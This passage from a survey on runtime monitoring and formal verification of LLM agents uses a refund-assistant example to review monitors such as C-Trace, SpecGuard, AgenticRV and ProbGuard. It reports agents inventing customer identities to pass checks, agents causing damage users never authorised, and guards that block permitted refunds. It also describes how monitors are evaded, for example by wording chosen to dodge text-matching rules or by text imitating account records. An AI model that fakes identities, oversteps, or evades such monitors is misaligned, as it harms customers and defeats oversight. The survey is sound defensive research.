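| Random sampling, assuming independence | 70% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Rounding each score | 70% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

The new method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per run on average, which is fast enough to run before a tool call. Praline took 1.0 to 7.2 seconds. On six tasks about leaks from cryptographic software, which were more complicated, the new method was slower than Praline (1.9 seconds against 0.3).

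The first column of results is less impressive than it looks, because a run counted as risky if its worst-case figure was high, and a method that never understates the worst case must catch every such run. The test did not measure whether any data would really have leaked, and the researchers generated the classifier scores and redaction failure rates at random. The evidence that the approximation is tight is more informative, since almost none of its blocks were unnecessary at any limit they tried. But they had to leave out tasks with more than 12 input facts and rules, because the exact program could not handle them.

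Long conversations are harder because the risks from individual messages can add up. If a call depends on ten messages, each with a risk of 0.1, the worst-case risk is 1, compared with 0.65 if the risks are independent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues concede that the bound can approach 1 in long runs even when every individual risk is small. When they specified that the files in a task tended to be sensitive together, the worst-case risk fell, and the semidefinite program could use this information. Random sampling still assumed independence, and at a limit of 0.2 only 61% of its blocks were justified, compared with 98% of the semidefinite program's.

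### An attacker who writes the input

All these calculations take the individual probabilities as given. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest estimating a tool's failure rate from labelled tests, with a Clopper-Pearson bound to allow for the limited sample. They assume that an attacker may know the policy, the tools and their failure rates, but that tool failures occur independently of what the attacker does.

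They give two possible reasons to accept this assumption. The classifier might read only text from trusted sources, or it might be robust to the changes an attacker can make. They leave it to others to check whether either is true.

Neither reason fits the refund assistant, where the customer writes the text that the language model reads. With a 0.02 chance of a wrong order and a 0.01 chance of a misread refusal, the worst case over all relationships between the errors is 0.03 for one pass through Collect and Confirm. If a customer uses the hostile wording, the chance of a wrong order is 0.30, but the program would still report 0.03 because it assumes that the error rates it is given are correct.

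### Turning a conversation into events

The classifier in these examples answers one question about each message, but a monitor for legal rules may need several kinds of information from the same conversation. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) presents C-Trace, a monitor for parts of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. C-Trace records a conversation as a sequence of events of six types: user messages, assistant messages, tool calls, tool results, consents and erasures. It then labels each event with the kinds of personal data it contains and the purposes it serves.

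Four rules examine the sequence. In the running example, the agent works for an online shop:

| Principle | Rule | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Using personal data for a purpose that needs consent requires an earlier consent event for that purpose | The agent sends a marketing email to a customer who never opted in |
| Purpose limitation | Every purpose must appear in the shop's policy | The agent exports an address to an analytics service that the policy doesn't mention |
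| Data minimisation | A tool call may contain only the data that its purpose needs | The agent adds a date of birth and a government ID to an order lookup |
| Erasure | After a person asks for deletion, no later event may disclose their data | The agent reads the customer's address back to them |

The consent rule has the same form as the refund assistant's confirmation rule, (¬ refund paid) W confirmed, but C-Trace sets the consent flag only from an explicit opt-in or a consent register. If a customer writes "I already consented to marketing yesterday, just sign me up", the monitor records an ordinary message rather than a consent event, and the email remains blocked.

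Erasure doesn't have this protection. C-Trace records an erasure when the customer clearly asks for one, so something has to recognise the request. The shop also has to choose which mistakes it can tolerate. It should count doubtful answers as "unclear", because mistaking a yes for "unclear" only means asking one more question, while mistaking a refusal for a yes means giving a refund.

Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace with agents for a shop, an airline, a hospital and a bank. All four agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and were set up to carry out requests without refusing. Each faced 400 attack conversations. When the labels were exactly right, the monitor let no violations through and blocked no legitimate conversations. The team describes this as a check of the rules' logic under ideal conditions, not a guarantee for a deployed system. They also wrote the policy in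 two other rule languages, and the verdicts matched on every trace they compared.

They then removed some of the data labels at random, as if the labelling code had missed a piece of personal data. The table gives the share of real violations that escaped, with the range across the four agents:

| Labels removed | Consent | Purpose limitation | Data minimisation | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–10% | 0% | 2–3% | 0–12% |
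| 25% | 12–28% | 0% | 8–24% | 12–33% |
| 50% | 37–53% | 0% | 20–45% | 16–60% |

The consent rule fails even though the consent record is exact, because the rule applies only to events that contain personal data. If the labelling code misses the email address in a marketing call, the rule is not applied to that call. Setting one proposition by code is therefore not enough to make a rule reliable if an interpreted proposition decides when the rule applies.

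Purpose limitation stayed at 0% because it depends on the purpose labels, which the test left intact. The policy gives each tool a fixed purpose, which needs no interpretation, but C-Trace also adds any purpose that the customer's request names. The experiment doesn't show what happens if C-Trace misses a purpose named in the request.

Adding wrong labels causes the opposite problem. When they were added at a 10% rate, the monitor blocked up to 16% of legitimate conversations. The results probably overstate how well C-Trace works, because the errors were random, and an attacker could exploit a systematic error every time. The attacks were fixed in advance and did not adapt to the monitor's decisions.

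The legal rules also need interpretation. Kahani and colleagues gave a language model the text of the GDPR and had it judge 251 violations that their test identified. The model agreed with the test on all of the erasure cases but only 71% of the consent cases. They attribute the difference to real doubt about when an action that begins as customer support requires consent.

### Checking what the assistant tells the customer

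None of the refund rules cover the truth of the assistant's replies, because the controller doesn't use those replies as input. In *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026) argue that formal verification of the dialogue is necessary to show that agents built on language models meet the robustness requirements of laws such as the EU's AI Act. Many older AI agents stored their beliefs and intentions explicitly and followed written rules for each move in a dialogue, so researchers could verify that they stayed consistent. A language model has no explicit record of its commitments, and it may follow a protocol for several turns and then contradict itself.

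In their proposal, a verification agent either questions the language model or watches it talk to a person. A function *f* translates each assertion into logic. The verifier combines the results (Σ_D) with the rules of the dialogue (Σ_P) and the properties the agent should have (Σ_V), then checks that they do not lead to a contradiction:

Σ_P ∪ Σ_D ∪ Σ_V ⊬ ⊥

Suppose the shop's policy allows refunds on opened boxes. The refund assistant tells a customer that opened boxes count as used, and a few turns later that used goods can't be refunded. Neither reply contradicts the policy by itself, but together they do.

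The difficulty is the function *f*. In the paper's example, the assertions already have a logical form, "*q* because *p*" and "*r* because *q*", so there is little to translate, but real replies are ordinary text. If *f* omits the remark about opened boxes, the verifier doesn't find the contradiction and the conversation passes. If *f* treats a question as an assertion, the verifier may report a contradiction that isn't there. Nieves and colleagues list a reliable mapping from conversations to formal states as an open problem.

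The paper has no experiments, and its argument supports a weaker conclusion than its title suggests. It makes a good case for checking commitments across a whole conversation, but a shop could get some of the same assurance by using fixed templates for statements about its policy and checking the templates once. For replies the language model writes freely, the proof would depend on *f*, just as the refund proof depends on the classifier in Confirm.

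### When the formula has the wrong meaning

Even if every flag were accurate, the shop could still prove the wrong rule, because refund policies are usually written in English and a language model may translate them into logic that is well formed but wrong. Dantas and colleagues cite figures from Planetarium, an older benchmark, on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language had the right meaning.

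Newer models seem to do considerably better. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. Each model translated a rule into logic, translated the formula back into English, and then translated that English into logic again. A solver checked whether the two formulas were equivalent, and they were for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law.

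The solver's check can fail when the first formula is right but a later step is wrong, so its results don't directly measure accuracy. One of the researchers compared 25 of Claude's formulas with the original rules, without knowing the solver's results, and found 21 faithful and four wrong in a detail. Only one of the 14 formulas that had passed the solver's check was wrong, compared with three of the 11 that had failed. The sample is small and only one person judged it, but it suggests that agreement is useful evidence.

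When the formulas disagreed, a language model looked for the faulty step and redid the work from there. After up to three repairs, the two formulas agreed for 79% to 86% of the rules when each model diagnosed its own errors, and for 91% to 95% when Claude diagnosed GPT's. But the formulas can also agree when both are wrong. If the first translation leaves out a condition, the English version made from it will too, and the second formula will match the first.

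Some rules defeated every repair method. Amrollahi and colleagues found four recurring difficulties, all of which could appear in a refund policy:

| Difficulty | Refund rule | Possible wrong translation |
|---|---|---|
| No suitable proposition | Pay only if the customer agreed | Uses "confirmed", the nearest one available |
| Nested "and" and "or" | The customer needs a receipt, and either a fault or a late delivery | Accepts a late delivery without a receipt |
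| Exception | Sale items are not refundable unless faulty | Refuses faulty sale items as well |
| Limit that depends on another fact | A manager approves refunds above €500, or above €200 for new customers | Applies the €500 limit to everyone |

Smaller models are cheaper to run but still make many mistakes. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to translate English into solver formulas, with customer-service chatbots in mind. On a general logic benchmark, its first attempt was equivalent to the correct formula 44% of the time. At least one of ten attempts was correct 55% of the time, but that helps only if someone can identify the correct one.

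Their training method can find doubtful cases. A larger model translates the same sentence ten times, and a solver groups the equivalent formulas. If most of the formulas fall into one group, that translation is probably right. If they fall into several groups, the sentence is hard or ambiguous, and a shop could have a person handle it.

A language model can also judge the translation. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) turns each formula back into English, has a judge score the result, and withholds the formula if the score is too low. In one rejected example, the judge scored the time limits 40 out of 100. But judges can miss small changes. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), a manual check of 50 cases found six errors that Claude Opus 4.5 had missed, including formulas that replaced one proposition with another. Writing "confirmed" for "agreed" would be that kind of error.

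Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, describe a system that translates policies into Cedar, a language for access rules. Ordinary software rejects rules that have syntax errors, contradict one another or can never apply, while a language model judges whether the rules match the original text. They used it on an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records, for which earlier researchers had written only 23 rules by hand.

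When Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of ordinary tasks, the translated policy blocked 94% to 100% of the runs that tried to change a record. They take the high rate as evidence that the translation covers more of the original policy. It could equally mean that the rules are too strict, since a policy that blocked every change would score 100%, and they did not measure whether the agent could still do its job. Two rules fired most often, 416 times each. One requires the agent to restate the patient's details before changing a record, and the other requires confirmation. Cedar does not store earlier requests, so another program has to keep track of whether anyone confirmed and supply that information.

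Sometimes the English has more than one correct reading. In "The assistant must ask the customer to confirm within ten minutes", the time limit may apply to the question or to the answer. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a test that asked ChatGPT to list every reading of five ambiguous sentences. ChatGPT returned 14 formulas, of which 11 matched a correct reading, and it found all the readings for three of the sentences. Its most common mistake was to attach a condition to the wrong time.

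When the formulas for two readings differ, a solver can help the shop choose between them by producing a conversation that one formula allows and the other forbids. For example, the assistant might ask after two minutes and the customer might confirm after fifteen. The shop's manager can decide, without reading either formula, whether that conversation should be allowed.

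## What can a monitor guarantee while the conversation is running?

A runtime monitor is a program that checks each event of a live conversation against a rule. It follows a single conversation, so it needs neither an accurate diagram of the controller nor an estimate of the language model's error rates. If every step has to wait for the monitor's approval, the monitor can guarantee that a forbidden step never takes effect, but not that the conversation reaches a good outcome. It also relies on the facts it receives, so a wrong "confirmed" flag makes its checks unreliable, as it would a proof.

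### The identity rule as a monitor

The monitor for "no refund before identity is checked" can be the same three-state automaton (Unchecked, Checked and Violated) that the earlier search combined with the flow graph. The automaton followed every path through the graph in that search, but as a monitor it follows only the events that the running program sends to it.

The table shows an ordinary conversation next to one that uses the faulty shortcut from Start to Confirm:

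| Ordinary conversation | Monitor | Conversation with the shortcut | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account found | Unchecked | Account found | Unchecked |
| Passcode matches | Checked | Latest order filled in | Unchecked |
| Order and amount extracted | Checked | Language model returns "yes" | Unchecked |
| Language model returns "yes" | Checked | Payment request | Violated |
| Payment request | Checked | | |

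The monitor stores only its current state, so each check takes the same time however long the conversation has run. It detects the shortcut even if the developer forgot to declare it in the diagram, but only when a customer takes it. The search would have found it before launch.

### Satisfied, violated or undecided

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give a monitor three possible verdicts. If *u* is the sequence of events so far, the rule is

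- satisfied if *u* followed by any infinite continuation obeys it;
- violated if *u* followed by any infinite continuation breaks it;
- undecided if some continuations obey it and others break it.

For the identity rule, these verdicts correspond to Checked, Violated and Unchecked. Bauer and colleagues also show how to turn a temporal formula into the smallest deterministic monitor that gives each correct verdict as early as possible.

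For many useful rules, a monitor can never return the verdict "satisfied" during a conversation. If the rule is that the assistant never pays twice, the verdict stays undecided as long as no second payment has occurred, because the next event could be one. A monitor that has reported no violation therefore guarantees only that the rule has not been broken so far.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) splits the "undecided" verdict in two, according to whether the rule would hold if the session ended now. Suppose the assistant must send a receipt after every refund. Between the refund and the receipt, it has not met the rule but still can. If the customer leaves at that point, the verdict becomes a failure. The paper's monitor, ContrAgent, uses this distinction at the end of a session to remind the agent of anything it still has to do.

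### What halting can enforce

A monitor that can only halt the program can enforce safety properties and nothing else. Fred Schneider published this result in 2000, and Xiao and colleagues adapt his approach to tool calls.

The monitor has to decide whether to halt a conversation using only the events so far. If it halts one conversation after some opening α, it would also halt every other conversation that begins with α. So every conversation the monitor rejects has a finite opening after which it rejects all continuations, which makes the property it enforces a safety property by definition.

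A monitor that works by halting the conversation cannot enforce every safety property, because it may be unable to recognise the bad event or to stop it in time. "The assistant never misstates the refund policy" is a safety property, since one false sentence about the policy violates it permanently, but to enforce it the monitor would need a reliable way to detect false sentences.

### Waiting for an answer

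"The customer eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, F (answer). A monitor can confirm it when the answer arrives but can never refute it, because the next event could always be the answer. The monitor can neither confirm nor refute the stronger rule that *every* question eventually gets an answer, however long the conversation runs, because a pending question could still be answered and the customer might always ask another.

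A checker that has the complete plan before anything runs can detect that a required step is missing. In one test by Nikolaou and colleagues, a language model planned to open a security ticket and leave it for the day shift. CaMeLoT rejected the plan because no later step resolved or escalated the ticket. A monitor running alongside the same agent could not have reached a verdict overnight, because the agent could still have resolved or escalated the ticket later.

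The rule that the assistant must answer each question becomes a safety property when it has a deadline. Suppose the assistant must answer within three events. A question sets a counter to 3, each event without an answer lowers it by one, and an answer clears it. If the counter reaches zero, the assistant has broken the rule, and no later event can undo the violation.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses a countdown like this for traffic rules, such as one that gives a car ten seconds to move off after a light turns green and the way is clear. The published automaton wrongly accepts a response that is one step late, because it reports a violation only if another step passes without a response after the counter has reached zero. The error hardly matters for a limit of 100 steps, but it matters more for the paper's emergency-stop rule, which has a limit of two.

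Counting events also fails when no events arrive, such as when a call to the language model never returns, so the shop needs a timer that sends the monitor an event at regular intervals. Ferrando (2026) points out in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that filtering out events that seem irrelevant slows a clock that counts events, so an old approval can look recent.

Even with a deadline, halting the assistant doesn't help, because a stopped assistant doesn't answer the customer either. The controller has to act before the deadline, for example by sending a fixed message and moving to Handoff. The shop can then guarantee a response by the deadline if the message counts as an answer and sending it doesn't depend on the language model.

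### Before the event or after it

A monitor that reads the payment service's log can report a wrong refund within milliseconds, but only after the money has gone. To prevent the refund, the monitor has to receive the payment *request*, and the controller has to wait for the monitor's verdict before sending that request. Ferrando's system, AgenticRV, distinguishes these two arrangements, because a monitor can't stop an action by receiving an event labelled "before" if the program carries on without waiting. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, acts earlier still, while the language model is generating the action.

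Ferrando proves that a monitor of the waiting kind prevents every violation of a safety property under four assumptions:

- every effect passes through the monitor;
- the monitor handles one request at a time and knows which effects have already happened;
- it rejects every request that would break the rule;
- a rejection really stops the request, and so does a failure of the monitor.

The proof is a short induction. Before anything happens, no rule has been broken. A blocked request changes nothing. A permitted request adds one effect, and the monitor has already checked that the history including this effect obeys the rule. Making sure the assumptions hold is harder. An old script with its own payment key would break the first, and two quick clicks on "yes" could break the second.

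A monitor also has to distinguish attempted actions from completed ones. In the conversation with the shortcut, the payment request moved the monitor to Violated. Suppose the controller blocks that request and sends the customer to Identify, where the passcode matches. A monitor that stays in Violated would then block a legitimate refund. Resetting the monitor after every rejection could erase something it still needs, such as the record of a withdrawn approval. ContrAgent instead removes a rejected call from the trace it checks. The shop should still keep the attempt in a separate log, since repeated attempts may be a sign of fraud.

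Ferrando tested AgenticRV on scripted workflows for an agent that responds to computer incidents. One monitor checked the order and age of approvals, and another checked the text and destination of reports. Without monitors, all six unsafe requests went through. Each monitor alone let two through, and together they blocked all six without blocking any of the 28 safe requests. In a second test, removing the incident number from the events let an approval for one incident authorise a report about another. The shop would have the same problem if its identity monitor mixed up events from two conversations.

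A shop can try to reverse a payment with a second transaction, but once a customer has read a mistaken reply, the shop can only send a correction, and by then the customer may have acted on the mistake. Many chat programs also display text as the language model generates it, so the customer may read the start of a forbidden reply before the monitor has enough text to recognise it. To enforce the rules, the controller must therefore hold back the whole reply until the monitor has checked it, so the customer waits longer for the first word.

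### Monitors for dialogue

*RV4Chatbot* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2024) describes an early monitor for chatbots that sort each message into one of a fixed set of intents and then choose from actions a developer wrote. The monitor checks every turn twice, first when the chatbot has recognised the user's intent and again before it carries out its chosen action. If either check fails, the chatbot explains the problem and waits for a new message. If the verdict is undecided, the conversation continues.

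Gatti and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that helps design a factory floor. Their monitor rejects a request to put a robot where another already stands, which requires remembering earlier turns. They connected the monitor to two chatbot platforms, Rasa and Dialogflow. They did not cover chatbots that generate their own replies, or check whether the classifier had recognised the user's intent correctly.

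TemporalGuard (Cohen et al., 2026) extends the idea to conversations with language models. It converts each message into propositions and checks rules about the past, according to *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking (Kekatos, Nestoridis et al., 2026). Such rules suit a monitor because at every turn it is already settled whether something has happened.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, apply temporal rules to jailbreaks that unfold over several turns. SpecGuard uses 58 fixed text-matching rules to decide which of 15 propositions hold in each exchange, such as "the user asks to continue" or "the reply contains procedural detail". It then checks ten forbidden patterns. One of them is:

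F (harmful aim ∧ X (request to continue ∧ substantive help))

X means "in the next exchange". The pattern matches if the user states a harmful aim in one exchange, then asks the assistant to continue in the next and gets real help. Its automaton has three states: searching, waiting and alarm. It starts in searching, moves to waiting when an exchange states a harmful aim, and moves to alarm if the next exchange completes the pattern. Otherwise, it stays in waiting if that exchange also states a harmful aim, and returns to searching if not. Every pattern requires evidence from the assistant's reply, so a harmful request that the assistant refuses does not trigger an alarm by itself.

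Li and colleagues tested SpecGuard on about 10,000 recorded conversations, alongside four language models trained to detect harmful content:

| Benchmark | SpecGuard: detected | SpecGuard: false alarms | Best detection by the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% | 2.8% | 62.7% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% | 10.7% | 48.8% |
| SafeMTData | 90.7% | 3.6% | 58.3% |

The comparison favours SpecGuard because the four models evaluated each exchange without the earlier ones. Comparing two versions of SpecGuard is a fairer test of temporal rules. When the team added the six patterns that span two exchanges to the four that cover only one, SpecGuard correctly flagged 381 more conversations and raised only 20 more false alarms. Both versions used the same propositions, so the gain came from relating one exchange to the next.

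These detection rates may not hold against an attacker who knows about the monitor. The test conversations were fixed in advance, and an attacker who could see the text-matching rules could look for wording that avoids them. Li and colleagues prove that each automaton matches its formula exactly, but the proof does not cover mistakes in extracting the propositions from the conversation.

False alarms also matter more in real use, where attacks are rare. About half of the benchmark conversations were ones SpecGuard should flag. If only one in a thousand were, the Chinese detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 28 false alarms for every correct alert. That might be acceptable for choosing conversations for a person to review, but it would be a poor basis for blocking replies automatically.

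### Replaying attacks on agents that use tools

Tool calls are easier to monitor than text because each has a name and a list of arguments. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC, through existing monitors. AgentDojo contains attacks that hide instructions in text the agent reads. STAC contains 483 attacks in which a series of ordinary-looking calls leads to a harmful one.

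The team wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one type of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a setting.

| Recorded runs | Flagged |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo, runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC, harmful final step | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |

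Four monitors flagged the same 347 STAC attacks. They included MonPoly and a version of it with a formally verified core, as well as DejaVu, which uses a different algorithm. Their agreement is good evidence that they applied the rules correctly. But all four read the same simplified log, so a mistake in preparing it would have affected them all.

The 136 attacks that the monitors missed in STAC ended in actions outside the five types, such as changing a calendar entry. Rules about actions also miss harm that occurs only in the text. Many of the unsafe cases in a third benchmark, R-Judge, involve bad advice or leaked private information. The rules flagged 23.6% of its unsafe records and 16.3% of its safe ones.

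The false alarms occur because none of the AgentDojo runs contains an approval, since the user sends only one message, at the start. The rule "no transfer without approval" therefore flags every transfer, including payments for bills the agent is supposed to pay. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. None of the benchmarks recorded timestamps either, so the team had to write its own logs to test timed rules, such as one that accepts consent only if it is less than 24 hours old.

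This is partly a weakness of the benchmarks. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service and requires the agent to ask before changing anything, 52.5% of recorded conversations contain explicit permission before the change. The refund assistant is even better suited to monitoring, because its controller records the identity check and the confirmation as separate events.

In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the first alarm came before the final harmful call. In another 17.7% it came at that call, which is still early enough to block the call if it has to wait for the monitor's verdict. Some of the earlier alarms may have been coincidental, because any unapproved email or payment sets off an alarm, even one the user asked for.

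More specific rules reduced false alarms. For the banking tasks, the team wrote a rule that allows transfers only to people already listed in the account records. This rule cut false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs compared with the general rule about moving money, but detection fell from 79% to 70%. The monitor identified account records by their format, so text imitating that format made it accept the attacker's account in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. The team then changed the rule to trust only the results of lookups the agent had actually made. The new version blocked every imitation they tested and detected as many attacks as before.

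### Predicting a violation

The monitors described so far react when a forbidden step arrives. ProbGuard is designed to warn earlier by estimating the probability that the rest of the run will stay safe. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues illustrate it with a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

An expert first chooses the predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about the current situation. In this example, the questions are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state, and one or more states count as unsafe.

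ProbGuard then learns a Markov chain from recorded runs. Like TraceToChain, it smooths the counts by adding 1, but only for possible moves, so impossible moves keep a probability of zero.

Finally, the model checker PRISM calculates, for each state, the probability that the system will never reach an unsafe state from there. During a live run, the monitor looks up the probability for the current state and intervenes if it is below a threshold θ. In the paper's example, the robot plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The probability is 0.86 and θ is 0.9, so the monitor intervenes.

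The refund assistant could use the same method. With the earlier figures for customers who go back from Confirm to Collect, the probability of avoiding a wrong refund is:

| | Collect | Confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Customer has not gone back | 96.4% | 98.5% |
| Customer has gone back | 87.6% | 89.5% |

With a threshold of 90%, the monitor would raise an alarm for every customer who goes back and for nobody else. The controller could then offer to connect those customers to a person. Without the predicate "has gone back", the estimates would never fall below 96%, so the monitor would never raise an alarm.

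Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. They tested two versions of the monitor, one that adds a warning to the agent's prompt and one that stops the task.

| Monitor | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warning, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
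| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |

The warning cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the baseline completion rate. That is a large improvement for such a simple intervention, but it does not guarantee safety, because the agent can ignore the warning. About one task in seven still ended unsafely.

### Thirty runs where the bound needs hundreds

The team also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a driving system built from neural networks and handwritten rules. Apollo contains no language model, so these tests provide little evidence about chatbots, but they show how the threshold affects warning times and false alarms. At θ = 0.3, the monitor warned of every violation 0.01 to 15.84 seconds in advance and raised no false alarms on separate safe runs. At 0.5, it flagged 75% of the safe runs. At 0.7, the longest warning time rose to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor flagged every safe run, so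 an alarm could not distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones.

ProbGuard has a formal bound on how many runs it needs to estimate the probability of staying safe to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. For the driving tests, the bound was between 185 and 1,016 runs, but Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 per scenario because they wanted to find out whether the monitor would be useful with little data. The household tests also used 30, although the bound for their smoothed chains was between 530 and about 100,000.

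With smoothing, driving would need far more runs than that, because the car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time. Suppose that in each step the car has a 1 in 100,000 chance of moving to a safe stop and the same chance of moving to a collision. The probability of an eventual collision is then one half. Overestimating the chance of the collision move by 1 in 100,000 raises that probability to two thirds. Short recordings contain few such moves, so the extra count that smoothing adds to each type of move can outweigh the real counts. The team therefore used plain frequencies for driving, which lowered the requirement to between 185 and 1,016 runs, but they still did not meet it.

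A score of 0.3 in these tests therefore means that the car has reached a kind of situation that often led to a violation in the recorded runs. It is not a 30% chance of staying safe with a known margin of error. The score can still be useful if someone tests it on new runs. If the estimates were accurate, at least half of all runs that fell below 0.5 would go on to a violation. Readers can't check this from the published false-alarm rates, because the team collected safe and unsafe runs separately.

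The shop could run that check on its own conversations by counting how many of those that fell below 0.9 ended in a wrong refund. It should do so even if it has enough data to meet the bound, because the bound covers errors in the estimated probabilities but not a missing predicate such as "has gone back", which no amount of data would correct.

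## Does blocking forbidden steps still let the task be completed?

A guard that blocks forbidden steps can leave a customer without a refund they were entitled to, because the language model may not find a permitted way to continue. How often this happens depends mainly on how accurately the guard recognises forbidden steps and what it does after blocking one. In one recent test, a guard halved the number of permitted changes an agent completed, but in several others, agents completed more tasks with a guard than without one.

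### Counting only success within the rules

If the refund assistant sent every conversation straight from Start to Handoff, it would satisfy every rule that only forbids actions, as would a plan that does nothing. The retry counter wouldn't prevent this, because a handoff counts as an ending. A deadline for answering wouldn't prevent it either, because the assistant could meet the deadline by quickly replying "I can't help with that."

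The safe success rate is the share of tasks that a system completes correctly without breaking a rule. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, calculate it as

safe success rate = (1/*n*) Σ *R*ᵢ (1 − *V*ᵢ)

where *n* is the number of tasks, *R*ᵢ is 1 if task *i* ended correctly and 0 otherwise, and *V*ᵢ is 1 if the system broke at least one rule along the way. If 80 of 100 customers get the right refund, but the assistant skipped the identity check for 15 of them, the success rate is 80% and the safe success rate is 65%.

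An assistant that refuses every refund scores zero on a test where all 100 customers deserve one. If the shop should refuse 40 of the 100, the same assistant scores 40%. Results for requests that should be granted and requests that should be refused are therefore worth reporting separately.

Recent benchmarks show that obeying rules and finishing tasks do not always go together. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), the language model that obeyed prohibitions most often, in 95.2% of the tasks that had any, ranked 14th of 16 overall. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the opposite problem in eleven language models doing office tasks. They reached the user's goal in 89.2% of runs, but in 11.4% of all runs they reached it while also causing damage the user had not authorised, so the safe success rate was 77.8%. Much of the damage came from ambiguous requests. When the request was unambiguous,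 only 4.1% of successful runs caused any.

### The verifier tax

Neither of those benchmarks blocked anything. Sah and colleagues tested whether blocking raises safe success, using the customer-service benchmark tau-bench. They ran 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks three times each under each setup. The benchmark judges success by comparing the final database with the correct one. A script searched the logs for three violations: changing data before checking the customer's identity, making an irreversible transaction without confirmation, and using an invented identifier.

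The team tested two small open-weight language models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three arrangements. In the first, the model acted alone. In the second, the same model took three roles: a planner, an actor that proposed each step, and a verifier that approved or rejected it. The third added the benchmark's rules to the verifier's prompt. After a rejection, the actor received the reason and could try again. After three rejections in one turn, the system carried out the last proposal, so the verifier could not guarantee that forbidden steps were blocked. Only 28 conversations reached that limit.

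| Language model and domain | Success, no verifier | Success, verifier with rules | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94.1% of forbidden proposals, but safe success stayed below 5% in all but one setting, where it was 5.3%. They call the extra computation a "verifier tax". Setups with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, though the planner accounted for part of the increase.

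Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, so these results do not show that blocking reduced it. The largest change was an increase, from one to seven of 150 airline conversations with GLM-4-9B. Agents that broke a rule almost every time they succeeded without the verifier still rarely succeeded safely with it.

### Invented identities

Most of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in retail were invented identifiers, which appeared in 93.7% of its conversations. In one example without a verifier, a customer hesitated to give personal details and asked for another way to confirm their identity. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the lookup tool accepted these details, and the task counted as a success.

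The verifier would probably have allowed the same lookup. Its prompt required it to approve any tool that searches for a customer, because the agent needs that search to establish identity. The 94.1% therefore can't include most of the invented identifiers. If the verifier had caught that share of them, the number still in the logs would imply more than 4,000 rejected proposals from this model in retail alone. The whole study recorded about 2,400 series of rejections, nearly all of them a single rejection.

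Sah and colleagues suggest having code reject any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result. The refund assistant's passcode check already gives similar protection.

Agents usually failed to complete the task after a block. GPT-OSS-20B completed it after 8 of 25 safety rejections (32.0%) in the airline domain and after none of three in retail. With so few cases, the 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals are wide, at 15% to 54% for airline and 0% to 71% for retail. These counts also include tasks completed while breaking a rule. GPT-OSS-20B had only one safe success in its 300 airline conversations with a verifier, so at most one of the eight completions followed every rule.

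The other major limitation is that both language models were small and failed most tasks even when no steps were blocked. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models may recover differently.

### Steering towards a permitted step

Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, replaces the language model's judgement of each step with a logical check and has the model write another call if the first fails. A developer states the rules in a small language, and Agent-C translates them into first-order logic, which can refer to "every step" and "some step". The shop's identity rule would become

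∀*t* [ *T*ₜ = refund → ∃*t*′ < *t* ( *T*ₜ′ = identify ∧ *φ* ) ]

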